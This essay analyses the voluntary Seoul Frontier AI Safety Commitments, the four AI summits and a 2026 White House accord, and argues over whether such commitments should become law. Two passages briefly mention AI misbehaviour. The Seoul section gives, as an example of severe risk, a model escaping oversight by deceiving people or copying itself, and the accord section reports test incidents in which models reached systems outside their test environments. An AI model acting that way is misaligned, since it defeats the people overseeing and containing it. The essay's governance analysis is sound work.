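# Mandatory or Voluntary AI Safety Commitments for Companies: The Debate After the Seoul and Paris Summits

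## The pledge made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). They promised to publish rules for handling the most serious risks of their most capable models, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. The commitments are voluntary, so a company can decline or withdraw from them without breaking any law written to require them. People have argued ever since about whether they should become law. Supporters of a law doubt that a company under pressure from competitors will keep to limits that it wrote for itself and can rewrite. Opponents think the science of measuring these risks is too young to be the basis for a law.

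More than two years later, the question is still open. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. President Trump and six technology companies signed a further pact on 29 September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, this pact is also voluntary and carries no penalties, and it came in a year when calls for regulation had grown louder, even inside the industry.

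### The terms of the debate

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence. A *developer*, in this debate, is a company that trains such models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that an earlier British government definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and that the Seoul version dropped the word "today's". Which models count as frontier therefore changes as the technology improves. GPT-4 and Claude 3 were frontier models when the paper was written but no longer are. On a literal reading, a model can drop out of the pledge's scope because a rival has released a better one, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

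Koessler and colleagues define *risk* as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Some industries set a numerical limit on it. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

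Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model with anything like that confidence, so developers tend to define their limits by what a model can do, using capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. OpenAI, for example, requires extra safeguards before releasing a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Koessler and colleagues reserve "risk threshold" for limits on risk itself and call limits on capability "capability thresholds". The Seoul text allows either, and people in the wider debate use *risk threshold* for any level of risk or capability beyond which a developer says it will not proceed without further safeguards.

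A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and respond to severe risks, and what level of risk it will not accept. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company framework followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The names vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but the purpose is the same. In Seoul, the companies promised that all of them would adopt this practice, which a few had already begun.

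The companies did not define *severe risk*, which in ordinary use means danger to the public on a large scale. Government ministers who met in Seoul the next day gave two examples in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The first is a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model that escapes human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. In the company frameworks that METR compared, the most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

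Some scholars think such a list is too short. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) would add large-scale discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption. They worry that too much focus on catastrophic misuse draws attention away from harms that current models already cause. A signatory can take either view. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code rather than pandemics.

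### The text, outcome by outcome

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a full copy of the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The pledge has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a few closing definitions.

In the preamble, the companies commit to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. They also affirm existing good practices, including red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), guarding unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), cites the voluntary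 commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 as one forerunner.

The preamble also lets the companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's head of global affairs, said her company particularly welcomed this emphasis. The provision is sensible for a young field, but it does not limit the direction of the change. A company that loosens its thresholds and publishes its reasons has still complied with it.

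**Outcome 1** covers identifying and managing risk, and contains most of the substance. In paragraph I, the companies commit to assessing the risks of their models throughout the models' life. This commitment is unconditional before release but applies only "as appropriate" before and during training. The assessments should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider tests by outside evaluators or governments, again "as appropriate". The text does not define deployment, so a company could take it to mean release to customers and leave out the weeks or months in which its own staff use a new model.

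Under Paragraph II, each company will set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and will monitor how close its models come to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and seek input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". Under the closing definitions, a company can base a threshold on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting of use or anything else relevant, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

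"Home government" means the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, so Britain, which brokered the pledge with South Korea, is not the home government of any of the sixteen companies. Google's laboratory DeepMind is in London, but Google is American. Britain could still be a "trusted actor", a term nobody defined.

Under paragraphs III and IV, the companies will explain how they will identify and apply safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or tightening the security around its weights, and what process they will follow if a model reaches a threshold. They will continue developing and deploying that model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where residual risks are those that remain after safeguards are applied. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

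Suppose a developer has declared it intolerable for a model to give a novice real help with a known pathogen, and tests show that its newest model can do this. The developer adds filters that block questions about dangerous biology, secures the model's weights and tests again. If it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it may release the model. If it judges that the risk is still too high and has no further safeguards to try, it has promised to stop. The same company chose the threshold, ran the tests, picked the safeguards and judged the result. The phrase "only if they assess" leaves that judgment to the company, which is one of the pledge's most important features.

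In paragraph V, the last in this group, the companies commit to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments, and to contribute to international standards and the science of risk assessment.

Outcome 2 is a single paragraph on accountability. The companies pledge to follow the first five paragraphs and to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work. Each company answers to its own governance structures and decides which resources are sufficient.

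**Outcome 3** is about transparency. Under paragraph VII, the companies will publish how they are carrying out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, published the day of the pledge, described this exception as a limit on the promise. The companies should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, they will explain "how, if at all," they involve outsiders in assessing risks, judging whether the framework is adequate and checking whether the company follows it, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

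The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the pledge. Three of these uses qualify commitments that involve outsiders: evaluations from outside the company, government input on thresholds, and disclosure to governments. The fourth qualifies assessment before and during training. The phrase isn't attached to the core duties to set thresholds, explain the safeguards and halt if they fail. The choice of verbs also softens the pledge, though less noticeably. The pledge usually uses "will" for broad duties, such as setting thresholds and assessing risks, and often uses "should" for the details that would let someone else check the work.

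### The signatories and the deadline

Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Two are from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and two are from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Zhipu.ai is Chinese. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said it was the first time so many leading AI companies from so many parts of the world had agreed to the same commitments.

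Four more companies joined later. The UK government updated its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. Zhipu had until then been the only Chinese signatory. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes a parallel set of voluntary commitments that seventeen Chinese developers had meanwhile made, including a promise to define "realistic" baselines for safety risk.

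The Seoul text sets only one deadline, which is that signatories were to publish a framework by the AI Action Summit in Paris, held on 10 and 11 February 2025. The original signatories had almost nine months to do this. The four late signatories joined three days before the summit opened, and the text sets no separate deadline for them. Several signatories had still not published a framework when METR compiled an early edition of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its index of frameworks.

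### What the pledge lacks

The signatories all promised to set risk thresholds, but the companies' text lets each one choose its own. Governments at Seoul spoke of working on common thresholds before the Paris summit. Raman and colleagues point out that no common definition or scale exists for deciding which risks are intolerable.

The companies' thresholds differ in substance. In the versions that METR collected in December 2025, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it helps a novice to *create* a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It meets Microsoft's equivalent if it helps someone with a scientific or technical education to develop and *deliver* one. A model that helped people to create a threat but not to deliver it might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Microsoft's, and both companies could test it honestly, reach opposite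 conclusions and keep their promises.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate body to define how much risk is too much. Setting any such limit, they say, involves weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much to spend on safety and choosing how to treat uncertainty. These are decisions on behalf of society, and a company that profits from the model is an odd choice to make them. The researchers still encourage companies to experiment with thresholds straight away.

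No institution is responsible for collecting the frameworks, judging whether they meet the pledge's eight paragraphs, or checking that each company follows its own. METR keeps its index on its own initiative and warns readers that a listing is not an endorsement.

The pledge also sets no penalty for a signatory that misses the deadline or ignores its own thresholds. Such a company may damage its reputation, but the text does not provide for removing it from the list of signatories. On the day of the announcement, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and set a precedent for global standards, but gave no date.

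Some of the pledge's supporters quoted by the UK government were more willing to talk about regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the signatory xAI, said that the pledge helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

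## How the summits have treated company obligations

The Seoul pledge came out of the second of four international AI summits, which were held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Governments did not place a legal duty on companies at any of them. They came closest to common rules in Seoul, where ministers planned to work out shared limits on risk, but the plan had disappeared by the Paris summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes a shift in the summits' focus from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's real-world impact by New Delhi. What governments wanted from companies changed similarly, from tests for dangerous capabilities in 2023 to usage statistics in 2026.

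### Bletchley Park: who tests the models

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the declaration that opened the summit series. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, gives companies that build unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. However, the governments only "encourage" all relevant actors to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, without naming any company or setting a date.

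The governments also committed themselves to little. They resolved to build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country would write its own, and accepted that their approaches might differ. They also recognised the importance of regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". Governments could sign this whether they wanted a strict law or no law at all.

Before the summit, its British hosts published an overview of good safety practice and encouraged the leading companies to publish their own policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs, according to the technology ministry's report to the UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). All seven, or their parent companies, signed the Seoul pledge six months later.

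On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), Rishi Sunak complained that only the companies developing new models were testing them for safety, and said that this had to change. Ten countries, the EU and a group of leading developers then reached an understanding, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. They planned to pay for public testing capacity and to share results with other countries where they could do so safely. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have a testing process ready for the next year's models. In a press release, the UK government called this a move away from letting companies alone judge safety.

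The understanding is weaker than the British account of it. Ministers told Parliament that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and that those attending had committed to work with the new institute on testing before release. The published document is a chair's statement, which summarises what the participants acknowledged and planned. It assigns developers a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing", but it does not commit any company to hand over a model, and it sets no date or level of access for doing so. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* described the deal as legally non-binding. A company that later refused the institute access would have contradicted the ministers' account, but it would not have broken a written promise in the statement.

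China did not take part in the testing understanding, though it had joined the broader declaration. Sunak attributed the agreement to "like-minded governments".

### Seoul: the plan for shared thresholds

The same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, the day of the company pledge. According to the Australian Department of Industry's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI and, in that connection, noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Noting a document is about the weakest acknowledgement diplomats can give it. The leaders did not endorse the pledge, offer to monitor it or mention turning it into law. In an annex, they said they hoped to build an international network for the science of AI safety, whose members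 might share information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate".

The next day, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU went further by recognising a role for governments in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own countries, and in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society on shared thresholds for when a model's risk would be severe without suitable safeguards. They listed factors that might inform this judgment, including the model's capabilities and propensities, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people could foreseeably misuse it, and where it will be used.

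This plan addressed a weakness of the company pledge, which let each company set its own threshold. If governments had agreed on how much help with a biological weapon counts as severe, for example, outsiders could have judged each company's threshold against that standard.

The ministers committed to less than the UK government announced, though. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the government said that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers themselves stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, which they could have met by presenting a paper. They named no body to draft it and no country to lead the work.

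The governments' thresholds would also have served a different purpose from the companies'. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would set the level at which risks become severe. So governments would have defined which models are dangerous without safeguards. That is a useful step towards regulation, but each company would still have made the central judgment, as under the pledge, of whether its safeguards were good enough.

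China attended in person and joined the ministers' discussions. It did not sign their statement.

### Paris: action and investment

France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and dropped "safety" from its name. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change as a move from managing risk to adopting AI. President Macron wanted to present an optimistic picture, with investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries as the main themes. He also wanted a much bigger event than Britain's, which had been capped at 100 people representing 30 countries. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended the French summit. France also announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in its AI sector over the following years.

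The Paris summit statement left out the shared thresholds. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, obtained a draft dated 30 January, eleven days before the summit opened. Its article *Leaked* reported that the draft did not discuss thresholds or include a plan to develop them later. The governments adopted the draft almost word for word. In the final version, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", using the same verb that leaders had used in Seoul. They ask nothing further of the companies that made those commitments.

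Governments' own commitments had little to do with severe risk. They announced a platform to support AI in the public interest, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use. Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an important step forward and that the public-interest platform was promising. He also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

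Governments quietly dropped the thresholds in Paris. Of the twenty-seven countries whose ministers had planned them in Seoul, twenty-one signed the Paris statement, including France and South Korea. Nine months may have been too short for anyone to produce credible thresholds, and the ministers in Seoul had acknowledged the need for more data. But governments that still wanted thresholds could have set a later deadline, and these did not. An extension was unlikely because Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them.

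The only deadline in the company pledge was the Paris summit. CSIS found that many signatories had met it, but that none presented its safety framework at the event. Instead, they talked about innovation and showed new products.

#### The refusals to sign

The Canadian copy of the statement lists sixty signatories: fifty-eight states, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts sixty-one. The United States and Britain did not sign, apparently for nearly opposite reasons.

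Britain complained that the text was too weak. A government spokesperson said that it did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" or deal with harder questions about national security, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The United States declined to give its reasons. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the diversity explanation as widespread speculation. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims that the American delegation had itself demanded that the text be weakened, then refused to sign it.

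RUSI adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had all joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Paris list.

#### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance set out the American position in his first address abroad. He told the summit that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to The Spectator's transcript. He argued that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. CSIS notes that he singled out two European laws, saying that the Digital Services Act pushed American companies towards censorship and that the General Data Protection Regulation hurt small firms.

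In a speech posted on Dailymotion, Vance says that the people who ask for safety regulation are very often those who already lead the market. He argues that when a "massive incumbent" asks for it, governments should consider whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. The R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation. That description is fair, although the statement offered in Paris would not have regulated anyone. Vance was arguing against European law and against where the earlier summits might have led.

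The Europeans disagreed with Vance less than the drama suggested, and none of the three most prominent speakers had come to Paris to ask companies for more. Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke, but CSIS points out that she too talked about action and optimism. DW reported that Macron told the summit he also favoured cutting red tape, but that trustworthy AI still needed regulation.

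#### The demand for requirements

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and had urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration. According to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, Tegmark said that governments should have used the summit to turn the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul into requirements. Companies would have to run safety tests before releasing new systems to the public, and share the results. In a statement to Euronews (2025), he blamed the declaration's weakness for countries' refusal to sign it. That matches the reason Britain gave, but not any reported reason for the United States' refusal.

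A summit could not have met his demand directly. Even a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and most would then need their own laws to make companies test anything. Governments in Paris could have promised to pass such laws by a certain date. The Deccan Herald column asks for something close to this, a deadline for creating binding international law. But the United States and China would probably not both have signed a statement with such a deadline, and the United States did not support even the much weaker text on offer.

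Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* went further and argued that the age of "polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments" had to end.

### New Delhi: usage data and languages

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Companies made new promises there, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which were also voluntary. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as participants alongside global frontier companies.

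Under the first of two commitments, companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Governments want this evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The second commitment concerns how well AI works in different languages and cultures. Companies and governments will develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for languages that current tests neglect, though Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* notes that the commitment allows "flexibility" in tools and methods.

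Both New Delhi promises have some value. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the second, on multilingual testing, as the first of its kind and credited it to years of research and advocacy, while acknowledging that it is not binding. Multilingual testing could help with severe risks, since a filter that catches a dangerous request in English may miss it in another language. The Partnership on AI, in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, saw the emphasis on usage data as a step towards openness about the effects of AI models, and wanted standardised monitoring to follow. Still, a company could keep both promises without testing a model for any dangerous capability, and New Delhi added nothing to the Seoul commitments on what should happen when a model becomes too risky to release.

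Governments also adopted a declaration. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary principles on AI development, access, trust and international cooperation, under seven headings that the hosts called *chakras*. A revised draft, circulated in the Council of the European Union as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all and the participants' belief that humanity should share the benefits of AI.

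The reported number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration varies, mainly because more countries joined later. On 21 February the Indian government announced that eighty-eight countries and international organisations had endorsed it. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these were eighty-six countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to ninety-one.

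ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration. The Trump administration had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. Its acceptance this time probably had more to do with the text than with a change of mind, because voluntary principles about sharing benefits commit a government to very little and its companies to nothing.

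### Why the summits produce non-binding texts

The record of who signed what explains a good deal.

| Text | Governments behind it | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
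| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only two of these texts carry the names of both the United States and China, where most of the relevant companies are based, and those two are broad statements of principle. China did not sign the two texts with the most specific plans for governments to test models or define severe risk. Summits work by agreement, so a host who wants many signatories has to remove whatever an important guest would reject. Important guests may still refuse to sign, as France discovered. CSIS thinks that the size of the Paris summit made consensus much harder to reach, though it also helped France attract investors.

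The host's control of the agenda matters at least as much. Britain wanted to talk about catastrophic risk and set up a testing institute. France wanted investment, and India wanted AI to serve poorer countries and speakers of more languages. These are all reasonable subjects for a summit, but each new host started again with its own agenda.

The summit series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Britain announced after Bletchley that South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months and that France would hold the next one in person. The threshold plan shows the weakness of this arrangement. Ministers in Seoul agreed to develop proposals for a summit that a different government would organise, but they put no official in charge of the work. When France chose another theme, nobody was responsible for following up on the proposals.

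The Paris summit statement was deliberately given no legal force. On 4 February 2025, six days before the summit opened, the Council of the European Union asked EU ambassadors to approve the statement as an "NBI" (non-binding instrument) in an internal note titled *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

### How far the climate comparison holds

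People on both sides compare the AI summits with the climate conferences. Sunak said at Bletchley that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, had inspired the plan for an international report on AI. The AI researcher Stephen Casper used the comparison to attack the Paris AI summit. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced, he asked readers to imagine that the 2015 Paris climate summit had called itself the "Energy Action Summit", invited leaders from across the fossil-fuel industry, raised money for fossil fuels and ignored the panel's reports.

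His point about the science has some support. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out about a week before the Paris summit, and Transformer reported that the organisers confined it to a side event while executives took the main stage. His point about industry is weaker, because climate diplomacy has not kept fossil-fuel companies out. The head of the United Arab Emirates' state oil company presided over the 2023 climate conference in Dubai.

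Climate conferences have institutions that the AI summits lack. They bring together the parties to a 1992 treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which has a permanent secretariat in Bonn. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every party must submit an emissions plan every five years and report on its progress, and experts review the reports. The agreement still resembles the Seoul pledge in that each country chooses its own target and no one can fine it for missing that target. Climate conferences also decide by consensus, so consensus alone can't explain why the AI summits have produced no binding text.

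Climate treaties legally require states to keep reporting to a permanent body, so a new conference host can't end the reporting. AI diplomacy has no such requirement. If it had, governments would at least have had to account at the Paris summit for the thresholds they planned in Seoul. A treaty doesn't guarantee success, however. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and global emissions are higher than they were in 1992. Climate treaties also place their duties on states, so an AI treaty modeled on them would still leave each government to write its own rules for companies.

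The signatories of the Paris statement reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI under UN auspices. These could provide the continuity that the summits lack, but neither has the power to impose a duty on a company. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and concentrating on processes like these. The summits continued, and the title of a Partnership on AI publication already mentions Geneva as the stop after New Delhi.

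### What voluntary summits made possible

The best defence of the summits is that companies from the United States, Europe, China and the Gulf signed the pledge in Seoul. As the table above shows, China's government joined neither the testing statement nor the threshold plan, but the Chinese company Zhipu signed the company pledge. The voluntary document therefore crossed a political divide that the more specific agreements between governments did not, only six months after the first summit. No one has negotiated an AI safety treaty that covers the same companies, and doing so would surely have taken longer.

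That breadth came partly from how little the companies had to agree on. A defender can answer that any shared pledge is a start, which later summits could tighten once the companies had joined. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, had hoped for roughly this. After Paris, he recalled writing that future summits needed to keep up momentum and "move towards binding commitments". He thought governments had instead "slammed the brakes".

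The later record supports him more than it supports the defenders. In Paris, governments merely noted the pledge. In New Delhi, they brought Indian and global companies together again, which shows that the summits can still get companies to sign. But they asked the companies for usage data and tests in more languages.

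## What makes a commitment voluntary or mandatory

A company could decline to sign the Seoul pledge, and in that sense the pledge is voluntary. That doesn't settle how tightly it constrains the companies that did sign. People who argue about "voluntary or mandatory" commitments are usually arguing about several questions at once:

1. May a company decline the commitment?
2. Who writes its content?
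3. Is it precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept it?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?
6. Can the company withdraw, or rewrite the commitment when it becomes inconvenient?

A commitment can be strict on some of these and loose on others. The Seoul pledge is loose on most of them, but a law can also be loose on several.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Scholars of international law met the same problem with treaties, some of which bind states to almost nothing. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues proposed three dimensions of how "legal" an arrangement is. *Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, making them legally responsible if they break it. *Precision* is how unambiguously the rule defines what the parties must, may or must not do. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties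 have given a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

The three dimensions can vary independently. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a binding treaty, but its duties are imprecise and it delegates little. A technical standard may oblige nobody, yet be precise enough for an engineer to tell exactly whether a product meets it. Abbott and colleagues call an arrangement "hard law" only if it is strong on all three, and "soft law" if it is weaker on any of them, so even a statute can be fairly soft.

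Most of the six questions fit this scheme. Whether a company may decline or withdraw is a matter of obligation, and who checks compliance is a matter of delegation. The consequences of a breach depend on both, because a company can break a legal duty with little consequence if nobody has the power to enforce it. The scheme is less helpful on who writes the content, because the states that negotiate a treaty are usually the ones it binds, while companies may be bound by commitments they did not write.

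### Who writes the rules

Under *self-regulation*, companies write, apply and check their own rules. Under *co-regulation*, the law sets the aim and industry writes the detailed rules, which a public authority can usually reject. Under *direct regulation*, a public authority writes the detailed rules and enforces them.

Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, pointing out that drug companies may not approve their own drugs and Boeing may not certify its own planes. The contrast is less clear for aircraft. American aviation law is about as direct as regulation gets, but the Federal Aviation Administration has long let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A regulator that lacks the staff or knowledge to check everything ends up relying on the company, however the arrangement is described in law.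 AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, so a regulator would face the same pressure under an AI law.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026, after a lunch at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump published the document on his social network. It is 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion blog.

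The accord describes four layers of control, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. First, during training and deployment, a company monitors what its models can do, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and whether they behave as intended. It also ensures that its models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the first three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

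Recent test incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

#### How far it binds the signatories

Companies were free not to sign. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and representatives of Microsoft attended the White House gathering. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed, although both had done so in Seoul.

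The accord is weakly worded, saying that the companies "believe" each of them "should" implement the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares this wording with the agreements negotiated by CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The author, who had a team at CFIUS, writes that any government lawyer would strike both words from such an agreement because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The author finds the word "will" only near the end of the accord, where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

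This reading is slightly too harsh. The accord also says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it, which is a promise that covers all four layers. The promise is still vague, because the accord calls for "robust" controls without saying what would make them robust.

As written, the accord's layers of checking are stronger than anything in the Seoul pledge, which left outside checks optional. But according to National Law Review, the accord leaves open who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, how it should test, and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

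Even the internal team could take very different forms. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (a 2025 paper) sets out the choices. Auditors might examine the model (for example, whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are valid), the systems around it (such as access controls and the protection of its weights) or the company's governance (such as who can override a decision to delay a release). The company might employ all the auditors itself, bring in specialists or hand the work to an outside firm. The accord calls for the team to check all the controls, including those against hacking, but doesn't specify how often or how thoroughly.

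The accord creates no penalty for a breach and names no agency to supervise compliance. It sets no deadlines, so a signatory that has not hired an auditor a year from now can say it still intends to. A signatory can also stop complying, because the accord sets no term and no procedure for leaving.

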